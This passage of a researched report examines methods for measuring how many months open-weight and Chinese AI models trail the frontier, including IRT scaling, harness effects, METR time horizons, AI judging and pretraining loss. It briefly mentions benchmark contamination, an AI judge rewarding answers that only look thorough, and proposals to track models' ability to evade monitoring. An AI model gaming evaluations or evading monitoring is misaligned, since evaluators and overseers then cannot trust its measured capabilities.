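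The newsletter Interconnects gives some support to this explanation. It describes open models as unexpectedly strong on many benchmarks but very far behind on a few unusual ones, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. They also seem less robust in use, for example on long documents. Narrower training would explain all of this, even if no test questions had leaked. Evaluators could test the explanation by giving every model the same practice on a task and seeing whether the difference disappears. They can do this with open models but rarely have enough access to closed ones.

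Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could have a similar effect. If the copied answers mostly concern popular kinds of problem, the student model will match its teacher on those and fall behind elsewhere. The student could also learn answers that its teacher had memorised, so a developer might contaminate a model without using the benchmark. Test scores alone can't distinguish distillation from other narrow training. In either case, the longer lag on private benchmarks may be more relevant to a user with unusual tasks.

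Serving errors are mistakes by the companies that host a model, and they make the model look worse than it is. The evaluators behind WeirdML, METR's time horizons and FrontierMath all use independent hosts for open models to keep their questions away from the models' developers. *How far behind are open models?* warns that serving errors could therefore lengthen the measured lag, especially on private benchmarks.

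Some of these errors are very large. The Decoder reports an Epoch AI comparison in which the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through two hosts and below 40% through two others. Causes of such errors include cut-off answers, length limits lower than advertised and settings that the host passes on incorrectly. At the frontier speed used here, a fall from 80% to 40% on a test with a slope of 1 would add about seven months to the measured lag. An evaluator would probably notice a fall that large, but a fall from 80% to 76% would be much harder to spot and would still add almost a month.

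## Do AI models meet the assumptions of these methods?

Item response theory assumes that a test measures one capability, that this capability stays fixed during the test, and that nothing else connects one answer or one test-taker with another. Treating score gaps as distances also requires a point to represent the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale. If the assumptions hold, a model's estimated capability doesn't depend on which items it took, and an item's estimated difficulty doesn't depend on which models tried it. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) calls this invariance an aspiration, because it fails when the theory's formula doesn't fit the data.

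AI models meet none of these conditions exactly. Failing to meet one affects the estimated lag mainly if it can change the order of the models.

### One capability or several?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for separate capabilities in the data behind the ECI. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first of these components accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar across benchmarks as different as science questions, programming and games, so a model that scores high on it is good at nearly everything.

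The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to computer-use tasks and negative weights to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. The analysis filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which probably made the results look more one-dimensional than they are.

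Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The Claude pattern slightly favours the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

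The difference matters for lags. Suppose the frontier stands at 3 units today in both coding and vision and gains a quarter of a unit a month in each. A new model from the trailing family reaches 3.25 in coding, a month ahead of the frontier, but only 1 in vision, eight months behind. Its lag then depends on how an index weights the two skills:

| Weight on coding | Weight on vision | Combined capability | Lag |
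|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.25 | none (one month ahead) |
| 75% | 25% | 2.69 | 1.25 months |
| 50% | 50% | 2.13 | 3.5 months |
| 25% | 75% | 1.56 | 5.75 months |
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 8 months |

The ECI gives more weight to skills that more benchmarks cover, so adding a few coding benchmarks could shorten this model's lag without any new release.

Having several dimensions of capability makes the lag ambiguous only when families have different profiles. If every family's vision capability were always two units below its coding capability, any mix of the two would rank the models in the same order and give the same first-crossing lag. In practice, profiles differ. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, six different models lead the nine tests. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did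 better in software engineering than their general ECI would predict. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general score.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, those five points equal more than four months of progress. The domain scales can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at programming, because the method makes each domain rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

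### Why correlations overstate the agreement

The usual evidence for a single dimension is that benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The correlation was almost as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79). But Epoch AI warns that sparse data covering a long period raises such correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

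This effect can be large. Suppose two tests each measure general capability plus a skill of their own, and a model's strength in each separate skill typically varies by the equivalent of four months of progress. The two tests would correlate at 0.87 among models spread evenly over three years of progress, but at only 0.16 among models spread evenly over six months. Measuring a lag of a few months requires comparing models that are close together, so a high correlation over the whole history of language models is weak evidence that the tests would agree on such a lag.

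Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, split models by release date to reduce this problem. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. The fall may be real, but the later group had only four models. With so few models, the first component would explain at least a third of the variance, and usually more, even if the scores were random.

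### Scales with four and eighteen dimensions

Analysts can score each model on several capabilities instead of one. A four-axis Bayesian version of the ECI separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark draws on the four skills in its own proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. Part of the improvement probably comes from the human test-takers in its data, who find the puzzles easy and graduate science hard, the reverse of many AI models.

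Estimating the extra axes requires more data than exist. Evaluators had tested only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and without further assumptions the program found different axes on different runs. It settled on one set only after its designers assumed that human experts are at least as good as generalists and that each new release in a model line probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

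ADeLe is a collection of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. An AI model rated how much each question demands on 18 dimensions, such as spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A tested model's score on a dimension is roughly the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more on any other dimension. The 21 models tested show progress on every group of dimensions, mostly close to linear. Larger models had more knowledge, while long reasoning mainly improved logic and abstraction, so models from two developers who invest differently will probably have different profiles.

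ADeLe scores have an advantage for measuring lags, because they don't change when evaluators test more models. But the 21 models included no Claude models, and the questions are text only. No question is rated above level 5, and the best models have already passed that level.

### Capability at which effort?

The formulas give each test-taker one capability, but a modern AI model has several effort settings, which control how long it reasons before answering. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on low effort ($0.98 per task) and 58 on maximum ($10.04 per task), while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore 11 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on low effort and 12 points ahead on maximum.

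Evaluators can treat each setting as a separate test-taker, which repairs the formula. They must still choose which setting represents the family when they calculate a lag. Suppose a trailing model comes out today, costs $1 a task and scores 50. Two invented frontier models came out earlier:

| Frontier model | Released | Score at $10 a task | Score at $1 a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 months ago | 52 | 44 |
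| L2 | 3 months ago | 60 | 51 |

If the analyst uses each model's best score, L1 was the first to match the trailing model, so the lag is eight months. If the analyst limits spending to $1 a task, L2 was the first, so the lag is three months. The longer figure suits a security agency that wants to know what was possible at any price, and the shorter one suits a company with a fixed budget.

A spending limit can also change which model leads. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 a task. That is three points below Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, but 20 points above Opus 5.5 at low effort, which costs nearly as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol.

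Developers can also change a model while keeping its name. Truong and colleagues estimated how safely successive versions of GPT-3.5 behaved, and the score rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 in November. It is therefore better to treat each dated version as a separate test-taker than to group versions under one product name.

### Tools, test software and hardware

In tests of long tasks, a model works inside a harness (also called a scaffold), which gives it instructions and tools, passes results back to it, and trims the conversation when it grows too long. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. On a test with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 65% would equal two and a half months of progress at the frontier speed used in the earlier examples.

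*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) argues that some apparent harness effects are luck. Swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of hard coding tasks, but so did running the same harness again. The paper also cites a benchmark on which five harnesses differed by 4.9 points with the same model, while twelve models differed by 16.8 points with the same harness. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found differences of only 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses for the same model, most of them statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) needed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

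On average, then, the choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of harness, but an average can hide the differences that matter most for a lag. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that the direction of the effect varies by model. Earlier research cited in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) suggests that weaker models depend more on the harness. If so, a poor harness will exaggerate a trailing model's lag.

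Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same harness but different limits on computing resources. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it made the test easier by letting the model use approaches that need a lot of memory. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below three percentage points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

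### What would be a fair pairing?

Epoch AI says a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but finding out what frontier models can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. A standard harness may still favor some models, because developers may train their models to work with particular tools. *Finding the Right Fit* cites evidence that agents trained with a minimal harness get much worse when the tools change. Letting each developer choose a harness avoids that disadvantage, but the result measures the developer's software as well as the model. Vats and Golev recommend choosing pairs of model and harness by success rate within a fixed budget of tokens and time.

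To measure a lag, evaluators should run the old frontier models with the same harness as the new trailing model. Suppose a frontier model scored 50% with the harness available at its release and would score 55% with today's. If evaluators use the newer harness only for the trailing model, the lag will look almost a month shorter because of the harness. Rerunning the old model with the newer harness removes this effect. The result then compares the models themselves, while the original scores show what customers could do at the time.

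### Related answers and related models

Item response theory calculates the probability of a set of results by multiplying the probabilities of the separate answers. This is valid only if, for a model of known capability, one answer gives no information about another. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested small language models for such links between answers. None of 12 sets of repeated runs showed a detectable link when each answer had its own random seed, the number that sets the random choices made while a model writes. When all the questions in a run shared one seed, the answers became linked, because a random draw that favoured the letter B on one question also favoured it on the others. Using the same worked examples across questions had a similar effect.

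Ali also gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, mostly due to one small model that chose A in 81% of its replies. Most of this pattern disappeared when Ali moved the options around and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every position. One skill then explained the results almost completely, which supports a one-dimensional scale for MMLU. But the test could easily have missed a weaker second skill. In simulations, it detected a second skill half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time.

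The extra pattern that remained came mostly from closely related models. When Ali kept only one model from each group of successive releases or variants, such as Llama 3 and 3.1, the pattern was no longer significant. Removing the same number of other models at random didn't have this effect.

Related answers and related models mainly make a lag estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose a 200-question test consists of 20 groups of ten, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.2 after allowing for capability. The test then gives as much information as 71 unrelated questions (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)). For a model one unit above the test's difficulty, the standard error of the lag rises from 0.9 to 1.5 months.

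Related models reduce the amount of evidence in the same way, as in the earlier example of 30 models from five developers. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now counts 264 models with an ECI score, but if they came in groups of six as closely related as in that example, they would provide only as much evidence as about 75 unrelated models. A shared base model, distillation or repeated versions of one product could create such groups. Analysts can allow for this by resampling whole families, instead of individual scores or models, when they calculate uncertainty.

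Dependence among models can also bias the estimated lag if one family supplies most of the anchor models, because that family's strengths then affect the estimated difficulty of the new test. But dependence can help if a trailing model learned from a leader's outputs and acquired a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses, since their relative position will depend less on which skills the index includes.

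### Do ten points mean the same everywhere?

Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain on the ECI to be equally "impressive" at every level, but Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*. The ECI spaces models using a logistic curve, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to one from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis argues that the results show fairly reliably which model is better, but that the size of the difference depends on the chosen formula.

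Time horizons are measured in minutes, a more familiar unit, but this doesn't settle the dispute. METR's 50% time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase was larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, whereas on a logarithmic scale it was 1.3 doublings, a large but ordinary advance. Lewis doubts that capability has any natural unit and suggests that money may be the least bad substitute.

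The spacing could also change over time. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of frontier progress on their scale almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration. Lewis points out that many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time, and that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Testing reasoning models on more reasoning tasks could have stretched both scales. Lewis considers the evidence for this far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would also explain the data.

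Unequal units on a score scale can distort score gaps but not first-crossing lags, which depend only on the order of the models. Differences in skill profiles, effort settings and harnesses can change that order, so they can distort both measures.

A lag estimated from a trend line may be wrong if the stretching began partway through the period the line covers. If the size of a point has changed since 2023, we can't safely compare an 8-point gap from that year with one from 2026.

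### The case for a single number

Ho and colleagues agree that one number can't fully describe a model, but they chose it for simplicity and tested how well it predicted the time horizons METR had measured. They fitted a line from capability score to the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of the measured models, then used it to predict the rest. The R² was 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in horizons. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but from only about ten models.

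This is good evidence that the combined scale measures something beyond the benchmarks used to build it, but weaker evidence that it can place a single model to within a few months. If the tested models were spread evenly over three years of progress, an R² of 0.85 would leave a typical error of about four months, which is as long as some of the lags people want to measure. Part of that error would come from the time horizons themselves.

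A single scale also makes better use of sparse data. In the four-axis version, each model had on average only about six scores to estimate four capabilities. A general lag is therefore a reasonable summary for families with similar profiles, and separate lags for programming, mathematics or vision can show whether the profiles are similar. For a buyer who needs only one of those skills, the separate lag is the better guide, even though it is based on fewer benchmarks.

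## Can a lag be measured without linking a long chain of tests?

A lag can be measured only in part without linking a long chain of tests. Models from the same period can take the same tests, so comparing them requires no links, but those tests won't work for much earlier or later models. Other methods replace the chain with another measure, such as the time people need for a task, the way models solve easy problems, or how well models predict text. All of these methods shorten the chain, but they have errors of their own.

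### Separate tests for separate periods

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study for the newsletter SemiAnalysis. They argue that every benchmark is a product of its era. For each era, they picked typical models and tests, combined the scores into one number, and measured how long open models took to catch up with the era's first closed model. The catch-up time fell by about half from each era to the next.

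The method works because a month is always the same length, while the amount of progress that one point represents varies between eras. Cloutier and colleagues also ran most of the tests themselves. They served each open model with the software, hardware and settings of its release period, and used fixed versions of the closed models. This removes much of the variation caused by mixing scores from different evaluators.

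The choice of tests and models is harder to defend. The researchers chose the tests by "a combination of personal taste and popularity". For the first era they used GSM8K, HumanEval (short programming problems), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). MMLU-Pro appeared in 2024, a year after Llama 2-70B, which the researchers treat as the first open model to approach the frontier. They describe their choice of models as subjective but consistent with expert consensus.

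Scores from Epoch AI, in a dataset that runs to December 2025, show how much the choice of closed model can matter:

| Era | Closed model | First open model with at least the same ECI | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5, March 2022 | Mixtral 8x22B, April 2024 | 25.1 months |
| Early scaling | GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 16.3 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
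| Reasoning | o1, December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 months |

Open models caught up faster in the second era whichever models we compare, which supports the study's main claim. But the fall in catch-up time could be anything from 56% to 83%, so "half as long" is less certain. The ECI scores of the early models are also very uncertain. Llama 2-70B, for example, has an interval from 96 to 117.

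Three eras provide only three catch-up times. Even if the times varied at random, they would come out in falling order one time in six. Suppose they were 16, 9 and 4 months. A straight line fitted to their logarithms implies that the time halves each era, but three points are too few to estimate the scatter around the line well. The 95% interval for the change per era therefore runs from a fall of 79% to a rise of 19%.

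A catch-up time can also be much longer than a first-crossing lag. DeepSeek-R1 scored four points higher than o1-preview on Epoch AI's scale, and the first closed model to match R1's score was o1, which had come out only 34 days before R1. Cloutier and colleagues find that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, widening when a closed developer makes an advance and narrowing as others copy it. A lag measured early in an era will therefore usually be longer than one measured late.

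### How long the task takes a person

METR, the research organisation behind the time horizons mentioned earlier, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. It gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k describes how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and a k of 1, a model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50% chance for a one-hour task and a 20% chance for a four-hour task.

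METR fits a logistic curve in which the logarithm of the time a task takes people replaces an item's difficulty. Because the difficulty comes from human times, METR can add a task without needing anchor models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also uses the logarithm of the horizon, because progress then follows a roughly straight line.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of task frontier models could complete had been doubling every four months. At that rate, a trailing model with a third of the frontier's horizon is about 6.3 months behind (4 × log₂ 3). First crossing doesn't need the doubling rate, but it does need horizons for both families. Its result can be coarse when the horizon jumps between releases, as it did from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. A trailing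 model with a horizon of 290 minutes would be matched to Opus 4.5, while one with 300 minutes would be matched to Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later.

METR's unit depends on accurate human times for the tasks. If every time were double its true value, all the horizons would double and the lag would stay the same. But if only the longest tasks had inflated times, the frontier model's horizon could be up to double its true value while a weaker model's was correct. That would add up to four months to a lag calculated from the gap between the two horizons. A first-crossing lag would be safer because it compares the trailing model with older frontier models that were tested mostly on shorter tasks.

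*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones require specialised knowledge and better problem-solving. A family that knows more about machine learning could therefore have a longer horizon without being any better at staying on task for hours.

#### Running out of long tasks

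A model's time horizon has to be extrapolated when it exceeds the longest tasks in the set. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours, and a model succeeds on 80% of the 20 tasks of that length. With a k of 1, its horizon is 64 hours, four times longer than anything it attempted. The standard error of a success rate of 80% on 20 tasks is 9 percentage points. Changing the success rate by one standard error either way gives horizons from 39 to 128 hours, a range equal to almost seven months of progress at the frontier. The true uncertainty would be larger, because k is also an estimate.

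tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* reports that METR ran out of sufficiently long tasks when it tested an early version of Mythos Preview. METR's next major update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, came out in November and covers publicly available models. It adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, so adding them reduces one kind of uncertainty and introduces another.

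The update found that progress was still exponential on some capabilities, but that models were worse at tasks requiring judgement than at programming. In one task the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A task that every model fails can't reveal a lag, so time horizons will mostly measure lags on work that a computer can check.

#### Horizons estimated from other scores

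Analysts sometimes estimate a model's horizon from its ECI score, which brings back the linked tests that measuring horizons was meant to avoid. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

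An error of that size would be serious for a forecast of what AI can do at work, but it wouldn't change a first-crossing lag if it applied equally to both families. The internal data come from two closed developers, so they can't show whether open models' benchmark results carry over to real work as well as closed models' do.

Epoch AI's estimate of how much the frontier sped up in 2024 also depends on the scale, at 90% on the ECI but only 40% on METR's horizons. A score gap equal to ten months of progress at the old speed would equal 5.3 months after a 90% speedup and 7.1 months after a 40% speedup.

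### How models solve the same easy problems

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, described earlier, used an AI judge's comparisons of correct solutions to predict how models would do on harder items. The researchers tested the method by simulating saturation with old results.

The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. Seven or eight models from one half-year served as references for eight target models from the next. The main test had 16 targets, from late 2025 and early 2026, and covered science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The researchers estimated each target's actual capability by fitting an item response theory (IRT) model to results on the remaining items.

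The judge had to say which of two solutions to a saturated item came from the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders, in case it tended to favour whichever solution came first. Comparisons between reference models, whose capabilities the researchers already knew, showed how often the judge preferred the better model. This gives the judge's sensitivity, the number of log-odds units that each unit of capability adds to its preference. The estimate for a target is then

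capability = reference model's capability + log-odds of the judge preferring the target / sensitivity

Suppose the sensitivity is 1.5 and the judge prefers the target to a reference model of capability 1.0 in 16 of 20 comparisons. The method adds one to both the wins and the losses to avoid infinite values, so the log-odds are ln(17/5), or 1.22. The target's estimated capability is then 1.0 + 1.22/1.5, or 1.8. The researchers averaged such estimates over many reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks on which the judge was more consistent.

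The mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline, which was the average of the reference models. That is a 5.3-fold reduction, but the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) fell only 2.3-fold, from 1.17 to 0.51.

We can put these errors in months by comparing them with the progress of the best open-weight models in the study between the first halves of 2025 and 2026:

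| Field | Squared error, baseline | Squared error, pairwise judging | Typical error, pairwise judging | Progress in a year | Typical error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 8.5 |
| Programming | 2.14 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1.04 | 4.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1.22 | 5.0 |

Even in programming, the typical error for one model is as long as many reported lags. The method is better than having no information about saturated items, but it is too imprecise to tell a lag of four months from one of eight. The improvement over the baseline was statistically significant only in programming and cybersecurity. Judging more items made the predictions worse in at least two cases, probably because the judge kept repeating the same mistake.

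The errors were much larger for the first reasoning models. In mathematics, the judge underestimated the five from early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units, which is more than two years of progress at the rate in the table. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for those models and 0.24 for the three that didn't reason at length. Hiding the reasoning from the judge removed only about half of the error.

Closed models pose another difficulty because their developers usually hide the models' reasoning. Removing the reasoning more than tripled the squared error in programming, cybersecurity and science. In a separate programming test where the judge saw no reasoning from any model, the method still beat the baseline on all six closed models.

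The judge may also reward solutions that only look thorough. In one physics example, it preferred GLM-5.2's answer to a shorter one from gpt-oss-20b because GLM-5.2 gave a full derivation. The derivation contained a mistake about the sum of two squared values, which the judge missed in either order of presentation. GLM-5.2 was the stronger model, so the verdict was still correct. But a trailing model trained on a leader's outputs might copy the leader's style more easily than its ability. The measured lag would then be too short. The study didn't test this.

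### Predicting text

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, MMLU scores can't rise much above 93% without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Text prediction has no such limit, because it has no pass mark or answer key. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and at 45% the loss would be 0.80. Perplexity expresses the same measure as e^loss.

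A lower loss is better, and loss can keep falling long after a benchmark saturates. It has a floor, because new text is never fully predictable, but nobody knows exactly where the floor is.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this measure for comparing developers and published OpenAI's own results to start the comparison. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with later models below 0.8.

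An analyst could in principle measure a lag by finding the first frontier model whose loss was as low as the trailing model's, but the frontier's loss hardly moved for years. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A loss gap of 0.01 would equal five and a half months of progress at the first rate and 23 days at the second. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A tiny error in a trailing model's loss could therefore change its estimated lag by years.

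#### What loss leaves out

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and praised the measure as a research tool, but objected to using it to set limits on AI development. His first objection is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks.

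OpenAI's models show how much this leaves out. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The losses come from 极客慢生活's commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

| Model | Release | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
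| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |

When o3 came out, it had the highest ECI of any publicly available model in Epoch AI's data. Measured by loss, it would have been about 11 months behind, because GPT-4o had already reached roughly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but its ECI was 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored ten points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with almost no change in loss.

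Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to manipulate. A developer could easily stay under a limit by changing its training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. If lags were published, a company that wants to look advanced would instead have an incentive to make its loss look better, but the numbers would still be hard to trust if developers measured them themselves. Kaplan's third objection is that limits on loss would push companies towards riskier reinforcement learning. This concerns regulation more than measurement, but it would affect lags indirectly, because loss would then miss even more of the progress.

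Alongside loss, he proposes tracking finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Measuring overall capability would bring back the problem of linking benchmarks as they saturate.

#### Comparing loss between companies

Existing loss figures can't be used to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Kaplan says that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). OpenAI's test text comes from its own code, which might also be easier for OpenAI's models to predict than for a rival's.

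Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.10. The total losses are 225 and 220, so the second model predicts the passage slightly better even though its loss per token is higher. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem.

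A fair comparison would therefore have to measure loss per character on the same private text for every model. Outside evaluators could run the test on open-weight models whenever the developer publishes the version from before reinforcement learning. For most closed models, the company would have to run it or give evaluators special access. The test would measure only the lag in pretraining, so it would miss advances like the one from GPT-4o to o3.

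## How large are the reported lags, and why do they differ?

In 2026, evaluators put the best open-weight or Chinese models two to eight months behind the frontier. Several of these estimates concern the same two models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches GLM-5.2 with one American model for general capability and a newer one for cyber. In October, Barry estimated the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

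| Source | Groups compared | Tests | Private tests | Linking method | Lag definition | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | nine, in five fields | two of nine | 1PL fit to single tasks | most similar American model | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and American models | nine, in four fields | one of nine | 1PL fit to single tasks | most similar American model | about 6 months |
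| CAISI, July | the same, cyber only | two current, two older | none | separate 1PL fit | most similar American model | about 4 months |
| AISI, July | two open models and closed models | short and long cyber tests | no figure | none needed | most similar closed model | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 and closed models | cyber benchmarks | no figure | cyber version of the ECI | date the frontier was at the same level | 6 to 7 months |
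| Epoch AI, May | open and closed models | ECI benchmarks | some | ECI | last frontier model not significantly better, daily average | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | ECI benchmarks | some | ECI | last date within one point, daily average | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| yaroslavvb, June | open and closed models | Artificial Analysis index | some | weighted average | first crossing | 3.4 months |
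| Raschka, December | open and closed models | Artificial Analysis tests | some | Progress Index | first crossing | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fitted a 1PL curve to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It weighted the fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally, so a benchmark with hundreds of tasks couldn't dominate the result.

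V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale (95% interval ±28). Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times V4 Pro's. The most similar American model was GPT-5, released about eight months before V4 Pro. The best American models had also tended to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months.

If GPT-5 scores about 800 too, the American frontier gained some 460 points between August 2025 and April 2026, or 54 a month. At that rate, an interval of 28 points equals about two weeks either way. That interval accounts for chance variation in the results on these tests, but choosing different tests can change the lag by months.

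On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro scored about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The following scores, which leave out cyber, show where the other six months of the lag come from. The GPT-5 scores are from an older CAISI (2025) evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and the GLM-5.2 scores are from the July assessment.

| Test | Private | GPT-5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
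|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | yes | – | 60% | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | no | 63% | 79% | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | mostly | – | 63% | 46% | – | 79% |
| FrontierScience | no | – | 72% | 74% | 75% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | no | 87% | 91% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
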